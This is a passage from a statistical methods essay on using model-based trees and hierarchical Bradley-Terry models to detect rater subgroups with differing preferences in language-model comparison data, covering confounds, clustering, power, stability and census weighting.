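Suppose direct and hedged answers are equally common, every rater prefers the direct answer 67% of the time, and the labelling model gets one label in ten wrong. When one answer in a pair is labelled direct and the other hedged, both labels are right 81% of the time. In 18% of cases the two answers are really of the same type, and in 1% both labels are wrong. The answer labelled direct will then win about 63% of the time. If the model gets three labels in ten wrong in French, the figure for French answers is about 57%. With enough data, the tree would separate French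 speakers from English speakers, and the French speakers would seem to choose less consistently, although both groups had the same preferences.

Even perfectly accurate labels leave out a lot of information. A refusal to explain how to make a weapon has the same label as a refusal to explain how to treat a cold, so a group of raters who ask more dangerous questions may appear to like refusals more.

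### Features in place of items

The tree can do without items altogether if the log-worth of an answer is a weighted sum of its features, such as its length, its tone or the amount of bold text. With Δ₁ to Δ_p for the differences between the two answers' features,

P(A beats B) = σ(β₁Δ₁ + β₂Δ₂ + … + β_pΔ_p)

This is the logistic regression that Liu and colleagues identified as the simplest reward model. The tree now tests whether the regression weights β are the same for all raters. No answer has to appear in more than one comparison, as long as someone can measure its features.

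Each comparison's score contribution is the prediction error multiplied by the feature differences between the two answers. Suppose the current weights give answer A a 60% chance of winning, and A is one standard deviation longer than B but has half a standard deviation less bold text. A rater who chooses B contributes −0.6 for length and +0.3 for bold text. If younger raters' contributions for length are mostly negative and older raters' are mostly positive, the tree will split on age.

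One of the two ways to fit this in R is with the `worth` argument of the function `pltree`. According to R Documentation's *Plackett-Luce Trees*, it accepts a linear model for the log-worths, along with a table of the items' features. This suits a fixed set of items, such as 28 models described by their average length and tone. But Turner and colleagues explain that their package stores every ranking with an entry for every item, so a dataset with 100,000 different answers would need a huge, mostly empty table.

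For answers that never recur, a logistic tree is more practical. Zeileis and Hothorn provide one in their function `glmtree`, where the analyst writes the regression to the left of a vertical bar and the splitting variables to the right:

`choice ~ 0 + length + bold | age + country`

Here `length` and `bold` are differences between the two answers, and the zero removes the intercept. An intercept would also estimate how much raters favour whichever answer appears first. An analyst who suspects that some groups simply click the first answer may want to keep the intercept.

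With five features, a group of 1,850 comparisons goes much further than it did with 28 models.

| | 28 models | 5 features |
|---|---|---|
| Free parameters per leaf | 27 | 5 |
| Comparisons per parameter | 69 | 370 |
| Value the statistic must exceed for a yes-or-no covariate, at 5% | 40.1 | 11.1 |
| Relative sample size for an 80% chance of detecting the same disagreement | 1.8 | 1 |

The last row assumes that the five features fully capture the disagreement. In that case, the tree of models needs nearly twice as much data to detect the disagreement, because it also tests 22 parameters that add nothing. If the groups disagree about something else, such as humour, the five-feature tree may miss it no matter how many comparisons there are.

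The effects of such features on real votes can be small. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 French-language votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where the public compares language models. Their regression includes which models wrote the answers and how the answers differ in formatting, length and language. With the other variables held fixed, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than the other answer had 11% higher odds of winning, an effect of 0.10 on the log-odds scale.

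Suppose one group of raters has this average liking for bold text and another group doesn't care about it. With 1,850 comparisons in each group and unrelated features, the difference would have to be about 0.13 to be significant in a test of that weight alone. The tree would therefore usually miss the difference. It would need about 5,800 comparisons in each group to have an 80% chance of finding it.

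Real features are also correlated, since long answers tend to have more lists, headings and bold text. When Zilinskas and colleagues estimated the effect of each formatting feature alone, bold text raised an answer's odds of winning by 27%. This fell to 19% when they added the other formatting features to the model, and to 11% when they also added length and language. Adding just the other formatting features reduced the effects of headings and lists by about 60% each. If length is a tree's only feature, older raters might therefore appear to dislike long answers when they actually dislike lists. With both features included, the tree could still make the right split, but the weights in its leaves would be too uncertain to distinguish the two explanations.

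Correctness is harder to measure than formatting, and it matters more. If correct answers tend to be longer and one group of raters checks facts more carefully, that group will seem to prefer longer answers. One could account for some models giving better answers by adding model identity to the regression, as Zilinskas and colleagues did. But with their 116 models and 13 features, every leaf would have 128 free parameters. It would be more practical to estimate the models' log-worths once from all raters, hold them fixed, and let only the feature weights vary across the tree.

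### Starting from a trained reward model

A reward model can take the place of those fixed log-worths. It has already learned a good deal about which answers people prefer, including differences in quality that no short list of features captures. The analyst can hold its predictions fixed and use the tree to look for groups that depart from them:

P(A beats B) = σ([r(x, A) − r(x, B)] + β₁Δ₁ + … + β_pΔ_p)

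The term in square brackets is an offset, a known quantity with no weight to estimate. If the reward model describes everyone equally well, the weights β should be close to zero in every group.

For example, suppose the reward model scores the longer of two answers 1.10 higher, which gives it a 75% chance of winning, but younger raters choose the longer answer in 78% of such pairs and older raters in 68%. If the answers differ by one unit of length, the weight of length would be +0.17 for the younger raters and −0.35 for the older ones. The reward model would underestimate how much younger raters like the longer answer and overestimate how much older raters do.

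The formula needs at least one free weight, because an offset on its own leaves the tree with nothing to test. Instead of adding features, the analyst can also multiply the reward difference by a free slope:

P(A beats B) = σ(γ[r(x, A) − r(x, B)])

This tree looks for groups whose choices follow the reward model more closely or less closely than average. A low γ could mean that a group chooses carelessly, or that its members disagree with the reward model in different directions.

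This use of a reward model combines existing parts. Zeileis and Hothorn's software passes the regression in each branch the right part of an offset, but the logistic function they write by hand to illustrate the method accepts an offset and doesn't use it. The ready-made `glmtree` is therefore safer than copying their example.

The reward model must also not have been trained on these comparisons. A large reward model can partly memorise its training data, including the choices of people with unusual tastes, which leaves less for the tree to find. The analyst should train the reward model on one set of raters and grow the tree on another.

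Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, comes closest to this approach, although the method uses ratings from 0 to 100 instead of choices, and no tree. Raj trained one reward model on pooled data from PRISM, then fitted a separate straight line for each of 1,394 raters:

rating = α_j × reward + β_j

The slope α_j measures how much rater j's ratings change when the reward rises by one unit, and the offset β_j measures how generous the rater is in general. Because some raters gave as few as six ratings, Raj pulled each rater's line towards the average, more strongly for raters with fewer ratings. The resulting lines predicted new ratings with 8.6% less error than a single line for everyone.

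Raj also tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or English fluency explained the slopes and offsets. After a correction for multiple tests, only the link between gender and the offset remained, and gender explained just 1.8% of the variance.

This is discouraging for a tree that splits on such characteristics. If the tree were fitted to choices, it could not have found even the link with gender, because the offset cancels in a comparison. Most of the improvement in Raj's predictions also came from the offsets. Adjusting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.5%, while adjusting only the slopes reduced it by 0.7%.

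A straight line with a positive slope cannot change the order of two answers, so Raj's test could find groups that use the rating scale differently or follow the reward model more or less closely, but not a group that prefers hedged answers when the reward model scores direct ones higher. A tree with the reward difference as an offset and hedging as a feature could find that group.

### Several comparisons from one rater

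The original method counts each rater as one unit, however many pairs that person judged. A logistic tree uses one row per comparison, so it treats 67 comparisons from one person as if they came from 67 people of the same age and country. If that person has unusual tastes, all 67 rows will reflect them, and the tree may split raters by age because of one person's preferences.

The solution is to add up the score contributions of each rater before estimating how much they vary. If S_g is the sum for rater g, the covariance estimate in the test becomes

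J = (1/n) · [S₁S₁ᵀ + S₂S₂ᵀ + … + S_GS_Gᵀ]

where G is the number of raters and n the number of comparisons. Take a rater who contributes +0.5 for an item in each of ten comparisons. Squaring the contributions separately and adding them gives 2.5, but the square of their sum is 25. If half of the contributions were −0.5, the sum would be zero. Ignoring the grouping therefore usually makes the p-values too small, because a rater's own choices tend to agree with each other.

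In Turner and colleagues' package, the analyst can group all rankings from one person into a single unit, as Turner and colleagues did with the four judgements from each farmer. R Documentation also lists a `cluster` argument, which specifies which rows belong together in the tests. This is more flexible because raters can belong to larger clusters, for example if they all received the same training from one contractor.

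Even with grouping, a rater with 144 comparisons affects the estimates far more than one with six. If the aim is to describe people rather than comparisons, the analyst can weight each comparison by one over the number of comparisons its rater made.

Rankings create a further dependence, because the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine answers are not 36 separate decisions. Someone who has put A above B and B above C has no choice left about A and C. The Plackett-Luce model avoids this by treating a ranking as a series of choices: the rater picks the best item, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For the three medical answers with worths of 6, 3 and 1, the probability of ranking the direct answer first, the hedged answer second and the refusal last is

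6/(6 + 3 + 1) × 3/(3 + 1) = 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45

A ranking of nine answers then counts as eight choices. With only two items, the Plackett-Luce formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, so a Plackett-Luce tree can combine rankings and pairwise comparisons, as it did for the beans.

### Items that never win or never lose

Every split leaves fewer comparisons in each branch. A model that occasionally wins in the full sample may lose every comparison among raters over 55. Its log-worth in that branch would be minus infinity, and the fit would fail. This can happen even if the final tree contains no such leaf, because the algorithm must also fit the groups on either side of every cutpoint it considers.

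Turner and colleagues solve the problem with an imaginary opponent, which they call a ghost item. By default, their software gives every real item half a win and half a loss against the ghost. Every item then has at least some of each, and the ghost connects items that nobody has compared directly or indirectly. This also moves the estimates slightly towards equal worth.

They demonstrate this with the 2002 season of the American racing series NASCAR, in which four of the 87 drivers finished last in every race they entered. An earlier analysis had to drop those four. With the ghost, their log-worths are finite, between −1.6 and −2.2 relative to another driver. The estimates are still imprecise, with standard errors around 1.8 or 1.9, because the ghost doesn't add evidence about the drivers.

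How much this distorts a tree depends on the size of the leaf. In a group the size of HUMAINE's, one extra comparison per model hardly matters next to 132 real ones. But if two items have been compared only five times and one won four, the extra comparisons lower its estimated chance of winning from 80% to about 77%. Small leaves will therefore show slightly weaker preferences than large ones, even if their raters feel just as strongly. The adjustment is usually unnecessary if every rater has judged every pair, and R Documentation switches it off for the data on *Germany's Next Topmodel*.

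### Different prompts and different pairs

None of these adjustments helps if groups of raters judged different things. The Tübingen psychologists showed everyone the same photographs, whereas raters of language models often write their own prompts. HUMAINE's participants chose their own topics and sent the same messages to both models. That made the comparison between models fair, but younger and older participants may still have talked about very different subjects.

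Suppose model M beats model N 70% of the time on coding questions and 40% of the time on health questions, whoever is judging. Coding makes up 70% of younger raters' prompts and 20% of older raters' prompts, and the rest are about health. M will then win about 61% of the younger raters' comparisons and 46% of the older raters'. With 200 raters in each group and one comparison each, the test statistic is about 9 and the p-value 0.003, so the tree would split on age even though younger and older raters have the same preferences on each topic.

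Features don't remove the problem, because people may value the same feature differently in different situations. In the Compar:IA data, Zilinskas and colleagues found that bold text had a much weaker association with winning in conversations with several turns. The users had decided whether to continue, so this doesn't show that longer conversations make people care less about bold text. But a tree could easily split off raters who have longer conversations as a group that dislikes it. A reward model used as an offset can account for some of the differences between prompts, as long as it predicts equally well for each group's prompts. If it predicts preferences less accurately on health questions, the people who ask them will seem to disagree with it more.

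The choice of pairs can also cause problems. HUMAINE used TrueSkill, a rating system designed for games, to select the pairs whose outcomes were most uncertain, and ran it separately for each demographic group. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) developed a method based on Swiss tournaments. Both avoided random pairs because they make poor use of a small budget for human judgements. On Compar:IA, users picked the two models themselves in 19% of the votes.

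If the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, choosing pairs based on earlier results affects the precision of the estimates but introduces no lasting bias, because the model accounts for the opponent's strength. But the model is never exactly right, so its estimates can depend on which pairs raters see. For example, if all raters prefer A to B, B to C and A to C 60% of the time each, the model can't reproduce their preferences, because the first two imply that A should beat C 69% of the time. If younger raters see only A against B and B against C, the model in their leaf will give A a 69% chance of beating C. If older raters see all three pairs equally often, the model in their leaf will give A a 63% chance. With enough data, the tree would separate the two groups even though they have the same preferences.

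The best protection is to assign prompts and pairs to raters at random, or at least to have all groups judge some of the same material. With existing data, the analyst can add the prompt's topic to the splitting variables. Turner and colleagues' trees allow this because they can split on the conditions of a judgement, such as the night temperatures in the bean trial, as well as on characteristics of the person who made it. In the example with M and N, the tree should split on topic, after which age would no longer make a difference. One rater's comparisons may then end up in different leaves, so the tests need the `cluster` argument. Raj also points to Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), who use causal models to study how user characteristics distort preference learning.

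Including topics only partly solves the problem. A question labeled "health" can be about vitamins or chemotherapy, and age groups may differ in which they ask about. If the tree still splits on age after topics are included, a difference in taste becomes more plausible, but unmeasured differences between the prompts could still explain the split.

### A test on recommendation algorithms

Using Bradley-Terry trees to rank recommendation algorithms, with datasets in place of raters, avoids most of these problems. *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* compares 14 algorithms on 89 datasets. Every algorithm ran on every dataset, so each dataset provides a comparison for all 91 pairs of algorithms, much as each person judged every pair in the original applications. An earlier benchmark of automated machine learning tools also used Bradley-Terry trees to find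 groups of tasks on which the tools ranked differently.

The recommender study tested the tree's predictions on datasets that were not used to grow it. It compared the predicted order of the algorithms with the actual order using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. A single Bradley-Terry ranking for all datasets scored 0.489, the tree scored 0.501, and a Bradley-Terry regression in which the characteristics of the datasets shift the log-worths scored 0.572.

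The tree did worse than the single ranking and the regression at picking the best algorithms. In five rounds with ten held-out datasets each, its first choice was among the true top three 64% of the time, compared with 78% for each of the other two. With 14 algorithms, there are 13 log-worths to estimate in each leaf, and dividing 89 datasets among the leaves gives each one little data. The regression uses all the datasets at once and can represent gradual changes, which probably explains much of its advantage.

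So a tree can find statistically significant groups and still predict no better than a pooled model that ignores them. Researchers could run the same check on RLHF data by holding out some raters, with all their comparisons, and testing whether the tree predicts those raters' choices better than the pooled model does.

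## How reliable the splits are, and how a hierarchical model compares

### Real differences that are too small to matter

In a large dataset, a split can be highly statistically significant and still be useless. Suppose two groups of raters each make 100,000 independent comparisons between answers A and B. One group chooses A 51% of the time and the other 49%. Using the method applied earlier to 200 raters, the test statistic is 80 and the p-value is less than one in a billion billion. With 1,000 comparisons in each group, the same percentages would give a statistic of 0.8, and the tree would not split. Both groups are close to indifferent, so a developer could ignore the disagreement in either case.

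Henninger, Debelak and Strobl (2022), in *A New Stopping Criterion for Rasch Trees*, measured how strongly the size of a Rasch tree depends on the size of the sample. Rasch trees are relatives of Bradley-Terry trees that look for exam questions whose difficulty differs between groups of people. In the Rasch model, the chance that a person answers a question correctly is σ(ability − difficulty), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with a person and a question in place of two items. The study used nine science questions from a German news magazine's online quiz. With a random sample of 500 people, the tree split once, on gender. With 5,000 people, it had seven leaves and also split on age, occupation and student status. In simulations, one question was harder for one of two groups by 0.4 on the log-odds scale, roughly the difference between a 50% and a 60% chance of success. The tree found this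 difference between 18% and 98% of the time, depending on the sample size.

When the groups don't differ at all, a larger sample doesn't make false splits more common. In the same simulations, about 5% of trees made a false split whether the sample had 500 people or 5,000. This 5% level holds for the whole tree only if everyone is alike. Henninger and colleagues conclude that it holds in general, because the algorithm tests the branches only after it has found a first split. But after one real split, the algorithm tests both branches at the 5% level, so the chance of at least one false split below is nearly 10%. Their results are consistent with this. In 100,000 simulated datasets with a real difference at a single cutpoint, 89,735 trees split, and 12% of those split more than once. Some of the extra splits probably corrected a first cutpoint that was slightly in the wrong place.

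### Pruning and effect sizes

Besides a stricter significance level, Zeileis and Hothorn suggest pruning trees from very large samples with an information criterion. Both of the standard criteria charge a price for every parameter. A split survives if twice the improvement in log-likelihood is greater than

penalty × number of extra parameters

where the penalty is 2 for the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and log n for the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), with n the number of observations.

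The extra parameters include the second set of log-worths and an allowance for the cutpoint search. Statisticians disagree about how many parameters the search should count as. The software counts it as one by default, and this choice can determine whether a split is kept. In the earlier example with 200 raters, splitting after age 44 gave a likelihood-ratio statistic of 12.9. This is above the BIC threshold of 2 × log 200 = 10.6, so the split is kept. If the analyst counted the search as three parameters, the threshold would be 21.2 and the split would be dropped.

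The table below shows what the thresholds for the first split would be for two groups the size of HUMAINE's, with 3,700 comparisons in total. The test in the third column is for a yes-or-no covariate.

| Model in each leaf | Extra parameters, including the split | 5% test | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features | 6 | 11.1 | 12 | 49 |
| 28 models | 28 | 40.1 | 56 | 230 |

Pruning by BIC amounts to a stricter significance test, and with enough data a trivial difference still passes. BIC would remove nearly any split from the tree of 28 models, including some that a developer would want to know about. But it would keep the split between the groups that chose A 51% and 49% of the time, even if the percentages were 50.6% and 49.4%, because the threshold for 200,000 comparisons is only 24.

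Henninger and colleagues therefore added a rule based on the size of the difference, borrowed from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American developer of exams. ETS multiplies a difference in log-odds by 2.35. It treats a result of up to 1 as negligible and 1.5 or more as large, provided that the result is also significantly greater than 1. Starting from a 50% chance, differences of 1 and 1.5 raise the chance to about 60% and 65%. After each split, the algorithm checks the difference on every question and undoes the split if all the differences are negligible. In simulations with 2,000 people and no real differences, the rule removed more than 90% of the false splits. With 500 people it removed hardly any, because in a small sample a difference that arises by chance must be large to be significant. The rule reduced the quiz tree from seven leaves to four.

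Their calculation is specific to exam questions, but an analyst can easily adapt it to a Bradley-Terry tree by taking the gap in log-worth between two items in one branch and subtracting the same gap in the other. In the 51–49 example this gives 0.08, or 0.19 on the ETS scale. The rule would be of little use for a tree of 28 models, because with 1,850 comparisons in each branch, chance alone would push some of the 378 gaps over the limit. The limits also come from exam fairness and may not suit preferences. A shift of ten percentage points may be unimportant for bold text but matter a great deal for refusals to answer medical questions.

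Henninger and colleagues point out that stopping early can also hide groups that differ further down the tree. In the quiz data, all the differences between students and non-students in one branch were negligible, so the rule removed that split. But the original tree had split the non-students again by age, and two questions differed by a medium amount between the age groups. An analyst who worries about this can grow the full tree and report the effect size at every split.

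### False splits from repeated raters

All of these calculations assume independent observations. The previous section explained how to group a rater's comparisons in the test, and a small calculation shows what happens without that step. Suppose each rater makes ten comparisons, and two score contributions from the same rater have a correlation of 0.2, called the intraclass correlation. If m is the number of comparisons per rater and ρ the correlation, the variance of a group's total is larger than it would be with independent comparisons by a factor of

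1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8

A statistic of 9.0 (p = 0.003) should therefore be 9.0 / 2.8 = 3.2 (p = 0.07), so the tree would no longer make the split.

A test that ignores this factor would find a false split about 24% of the time instead of 5%. With 67 comparisons per rater, the median in the Community Alignment data, the false split rate would be 60%. Even a correlation of 0.02, which an analyst could easily overlook, would raise the rate from 5% to about 20% with that many comparisons. So collecting more comparisons from the same people makes the problem worse unless the test accounts for which comparisons came from the same rater.

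### Groups that the tree misses

Small groups are hard to detect because they contribute little to the test, however unusual their preferences. Suppose each rater makes one comparison, and the probability of choosing A is 50% for most raters and 60% for a minority. The chances of detecting the minority with a test of this covariate alone are roughly as follows.

| Minority's share of raters | Chance of a split with 1,000 raters | Raters needed for an 80% chance |
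|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 800 |
| 20% | 72% | 1,200 |
| 5% | 28% | 4,100 |
| 2% | 14% | 10,000 |

These figures are optimistic because correcting for tests of several covariates lowers the chances further, as does a covariate with many categories. If the minority is one of 20 countries, the statistic must exceed 30.1 instead of 3.8, even though the other 19 countries add only noise.

More comparisons from each rater help up to a point. With an intraclass correlation of 0.2, ten comparisons from one person give as much information as 3.6 independent ones, and no number of comparisons from one person gives more than five would. Recruiting more people from the minority works better. If they made up half the sample, 800 raters would be enough, but the analyst would then have to weight the results to describe the whole population.

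A larger sample doesn't help the tree find every kind of disagreement. Suppose young left-wing raters and old right-wing raters choose A 70% of the time, while old left-wing raters and young right-wing raters choose it 30% of the time.

| | Left-wing | Right-wing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Old | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If all four groups are the same size, neither age nor politics has any effect on its own. The tree tests one covariate at a time, so with a pure interaction like this it nearly always stops before the first split. If it did split on age, the disagreement would be obvious, because with 100 raters in each group, politics would have a test statistic of 32 in each branch.

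Exact cancellation is rare. With 150 young left-wing raters, 50 young right-wing raters and 100 in each of the other groups, young raters would choose A 60% of the time and old raters 50%. If the tree tested only age, it would have about an even chance of splitting on it, and after that split it would find the remaining differences. But when cancellation is partial, a large disagreement can still produce only a small average difference, which the tree may miss.

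An analyst who suspects a particular interaction can give the algorithm a combined covariate with one category for each of the four groups. Alternatively, the analyst can let the tree make unpromising splits and prune it afterwards. Zeileis and Hothorn do this on their diabetes data by raising the significance level from 5% to 90% and then pruning with BIC, and they get the same three leaves as before. In the example with age and politics, the same procedure would usually find all four groups. Splitting the raters into these groups improves the likelihood-ratio statistic by about 66, well above the BIC threshold of 36.

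### Splits that change with the sample

Even when a tree has the right number of leaves, its splits can depend on chance. Each split uses the covariate with the smallest p-value, and the next smallest is often close. In the example where 70% of 100 younger raters and 45% of 100 older ones chose A, the statistic was 12.8. If those were the true percentages, repeating the study with 200 new raters would give a statistic between about 3 and 30 in 95% of cases. A covariate with a statistic of 11 could easily replace age as the split in the next sample. The rest of the tree below that split would then change too, because the branches would contain different people.

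The standard way to check whether the splits are reliable is to grow many trees from altered versions of the data. In bootstrap sampling, the analyst draws raters at random with replacement until the new sample is as large as the original, so some raters appear several times and others not at all. When each rater makes several comparisons, it is important to draw whole raters rather than single comparisons. *A Toolkit for Stability Assessment of Tree-Based Learners* (Philipp, Zeileis and Strobl, 2016) introduced stablelearner, an R package that automates the procedure and records how often each covariate appears in the trees and where the cutpoints fall.

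They tried it on a tree that predicts which of the Titanic's 1,317 passengers survived. The original tree split first on fare, but a tree from one bootstrap sample split first on gender. Across 500 bootstrap samples, each covariate appeared in the following percentage of trees.

| Covariate | In the original tree | Trees that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Yes | 100% |
| Class | Yes | 100% |
| Age | Yes | 99% |
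| Fare | Yes | 92% |
| Siblings and spouses aboard | Yes | 79% |
| Port of embarkation | No | 56% |
| Parents and children aboard | No | 38% |

The first two trees shared many splits in a different order, so they were more alike than they looked. Philipp and colleagues show that two trees with different first splits can even produce the same groups. An analyst should therefore focus on the final groups and the covariates that define them more than on which split comes first. The cutpoints varied more. Both trees split age at 4, but the second split on age was at 54 in one tree and at 36 in the other.

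Splits can be much less reliable than this. Schneider, Zeileis and Strobl (2020), in *Stability Assessment of Tree Ensembles and Psychotrees Using the stablelearner Package*, tested a Rasch tree for a questionnaire on verbal aggression. The original tree, grown from 316 people, split on gender with a p-value of 0.02. They drew 500 subsamples, each with 63.2% of the people and nobody included twice, and grew a tree from each. Only 27% of the new trees split on gender, and nearly all the others didn't split at all.

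A subsample of 200 people has less power than the full sample, and by a rough calculation this alone would bring the figure down to around 30%. So the result mostly confirms that a p-value of 0.02 is weak evidence for a split. Bootstrap samples produce too many splits because the test counts copies of one rater as different people, which exaggerates chance patterns. For a yes-or-no covariate with no effect and a single free log-worth, about 17% of bootstrap samples would produce a split on average, instead of 5%. Schneider and colleagues found that the results depend strongly on the sampling method, and that subsampling seemed to work well. There is no accepted percentage above which a split counts as stable.

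How stable a tree can be also depends on whether preferences change abruptly or gradually. *Detecting parameter heterogeneity in psychometric models by means of model-based recursive partitioning* (Strobl, Zeileis and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulation in which trees from different samples made very similar predictions if the true relationship was a single step and there was enough data. If the relationship was smooth, the trees remained unstable even in large samples. So more data will locate the cutpoint if raters' tastes change abruptly at some age, but not if they drift over a lifetime, because then there is no true cutpoint and the tree will split at a different age in each sample.

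None of these measurements comes from a Bradley-Terry tree, though the same tools should work for one. In the data on *Germany's Next Topmodel*, the split on age (p = 0.0008) would probably appear in most new samples, but the cutoff age of 52 might well change.

To check whether the splits are useful, the analyst needs the held-out raters suggested in the previous section. Resampling can't show this, because all the resampled trees come from the same raters. Held-out raters provide a fair test of each split because the covariate and cutpoint are already fixed, so there is no search to correct for. They also provide better estimates of the worths in each leaf. The original estimates tend to exaggerate the differences between leaves, since the algorithm chose the cutpoints that made the groups look most different.

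One can measure how much a split improves predictions by comparing the standard reward-model loss on held-out raters with and without it. If those raters behaved like the original 200, with 70% of the younger and 45% of the older ones choosing A, the split would lower the loss from 0.682 to 0.650. For the groups that chose A 51% and 49% of the time, the loss would fall from 0.6931 to 0.6929, a negligible improvement.

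### The hierarchical model used for HUMAINE

Many of these problems arise because the tree either separates two groups completely or treats them as identical. A hierarchical model, the main alternative for this kind of data, avoids that choice by giving every group its own adjustment and keeping it small unless the data support a larger one. Petrova and colleagues used such a model to rank the 28 language models in HUMAINE.

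Each language model i has a baseline skill θ_i, which is the same for everyone. It also has an adjustment a_i for each age group, ethnic group and political group. For a given rater, the model adds up the three adjustments that apply:

Δ_i = a_i(age group) + a_i(ethnic group) + a_i(political group)

The advantage of model i over model j for that rater is then

η = (θ_i − θ_j) + (1/√3)(Δ_i − Δ_j)

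The factor 1/√3 keeps the combined effect of three characteristics on the same scale as the effect of one. If a characteristic is missing, the model sets its adjustment to zero, so it can still use the rater's votes. If a rater belongs to two groups of the same kind, such as two ethnic groups, the model averages the two adjustments.

Since participants could declare a tie, the chances of a win for i, a tie and a win for j are in the proportions

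e^η : ν : e^(−η)

This is the Davidson model described earlier, written in different notation. The odds that i beats j are e^(2η), so η is half the difference in log-worth.

For example, suppose model M's baseline skill is 0.10 higher than model N's. For a young rater, M's adjustments are higher than N's by 0.12 for age and 0.02 for ethnicity, and lower by 0.05 for politics, a total of 0.09. M's advantage is 0.10 + 0.09/√3 = 0.15, and M wins 58% of the comparisons that aren't ties. For an older rater with the same ethnicity and politics, M's age adjustment might be 0.12 lower than N's. M's advantage then falls to 0.01, and M wins 51%.

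### How partial pooling works

The method is Bayesian, so it starts from a prior distribution, which describes how large the adjustments are likely to be before any data come in. Petrova and colleagues draw the adjustments for each characteristic from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ. The model estimates a separate τ for age, ethnicity and politics. If age groups disagree a lot, the τ for age grows and the age adjustments can be large. If political groups mostly agree, their τ shrinks and pulls all the political adjustments towards zero. Comparing the three values also shows that age matters most.

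The prior for τ is an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/12. At that value, the log-odds of one model beating another would typically differ by about 0.19 between two groups, such as when one group prefers the first model 50% of the time and the other 55%. The prior gives only a 5% chance that τ is above 0.25, the value at which a typical difference would be 50% in one group and 64% in the other. The prior therefore favors modest disagreement, and the method estimates larger differences only when there is good evidence for them.

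A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose groups typically differ from the average by 0.19 in the log-odds between two models, and the raw data put one group 0.50 away from it. The best estimate multiplies the raw difference by

0.19² / (0.19² + standard error²)

For a group with 1,850 comparisons, the standard error was about 0.24, so the hierarchical model's estimate is 0.19. The estimate would be 0.43 with ten times as many comparisons and only 0.03 with a tenth as many. This effect is called partial pooling. The fewer comparisons a group has, the more its estimate depends on data from everyone else.

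### Weighting by the census

HUMAINE recruited similar numbers from each demographic group, which gives small groups more influence than they have in the population. After fitting the model, Petrova and colleagues correct for this with the American and British censuses. The population-adjusted skill of model i is

θ_i(population) = θ_i + (1/√3) × [weighted average of a_i over age groups + the same for ethnic groups + the same for political groups]

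where the weights are each group's share of the population. This combination lets them recruit enough people from a minority to measure its preferences without letting it dominate the overall ranking.

The weighting needs only the separate shares for age, ethnicity and politics, because the three adjustments are added together. With a tree, the analyst would need the population share of every leaf. No census could provide the share for the leaf of women up to 52 who didn't watch *Germany's Next Topmodel* regularly.

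### Choosing between the two

Nobody seems to have fitted a Bradley-Terry tree to HUMAINE's votes, so the comparison has to be based on how the methods work. For small groups, the hierarchical model is clearly better. A 5% minority would often get no leaf of its own, and the tree would then give its members the same worths as everyone else. The hierarchical model gives them their own estimate, with a range of uncertainty. But a reader who ignores the range can mistake a real difference for agreement. In the calculation above, a group with 185 comparisons and a true difference of 0.50 would typically get an estimate near 0.03.

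The tree handles interactions better than an additive model does. In the contestant data, the difference between men and women appeared in only one branch, whereas an additive model would spread it over everyone. Neither method finds the pure interaction between age and politics, for which all the adjustments in the additive model would be zero. The hierarchical model could include an adjustment for every combination of characteristics, and partial pooling would keep most of them small. HUMAINE's groups form 96 combinations (36 in the United States and 60 in Britain), so with 28 language models this would add 2,688 adjustments for each question that participants answered.

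The tree also has the advantage when nobody knows where preferences change. Petrova and colleagues fixed the age groups in advance at 18–34, 35–54 and 55 or over. If tastes changed at 65, the oldest group would mix two kinds of rater and its adjustment would fit neither. A tree could find the change, but only if the dataset records age in years. If it records only the three age groups, the tree has two possible cutpoints and loses most of this advantage.

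A small tree is easier to read than the hierarchical model. A reader can follow two or three splits to a leaf and see its ranking, whereas the hierarchical model has 616 adjustments for every question, one for each combination of 28 models and 22 groups. But the tree's clear boundaries suggest more certainty than the data may justify, and checking this takes hundreds of refits. The hierarchical model reports uncertainty directly, for instance as the probability that a given model is the best, though these probabilities depend on its assumptions. It also has no term for the individual rater, although people could take part more than once. This is probably a minor problem in HUMAINE, where the number of judgements suggests that few people came back often. In a dataset with 67 comparisons per person, it would make the hierarchical model's uncertainty ranges far too narrow.

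*The Bradley–Terry Regression Trunk approach for Modeling Preference Data with Small Trees* offers a compromise between the two. But the published version has no parameter for ties and no partial pooling, so it would need extending before it could handle votes like HUMAINE's.

An analyst can also use the two methods in turn. They can grow a tree on half of the raters to look for cutpoints and combinations of characteristics that nobody had thought of, then add these to a hierarchical model as extra adjustments and fit it to the other half. If a split was only due to chance, its adjustment will shrink towards zero.

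## What a split means: different tastes, different care or a different reading of the task

The tree tests only whether choice probabilities differ between groups, so a split that replicates on new raters still needs an interpretation. Even when all raters judge the same prompts, these probabilities can differ because the groups like different things, because one group chooses less carefully, or because the groups understand the question differently.

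Suppose 200 careful raters and 200 hurried raters each choose once between answers A and B. Of the careful raters, 82% choose A, compared with 68% of the hurried raters. Both groups prefer A, but the log-odds are half as large for the hurried raters (0.75 instead of 1.52). The test statistic is 10.5 and the p-value is 0.001, so a tree given the time each rater took would separate the two groups.

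### Weaker preferences or more error

To separate taste from error, we can write the Bradley-Terry formula with a scale factor λ, which is smaller for people who choose less consistently:

P(A beats B) = σ(λ(u_A − u_B))

This is the ambiguity from the first section. A λ of 0.5 with the careful raters' gap of 1.52 predicts that 68% of hurried raters choose A, and so does a λ of 1 with half that gap. Adding more hurried raters therefore wouldn't show which explanation is right.

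Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison*, warned market researchers about this problem. Researchers still often ignore the warning. *Exploring the importance of controlling heteroskedasticity and heterogeneity in health valuation* cites a review that found that most published studies of differences in health preferences had not controlled for differences in error.

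Adding a third answer, C, can help distinguish more errors from different tastes. If the hurried raters only make more errors, all their log-odds should shrink by the same factor. If they have different tastes, the log-odds can change by different factors or change sign. In the invented data below, each group compares each pair 200 times.

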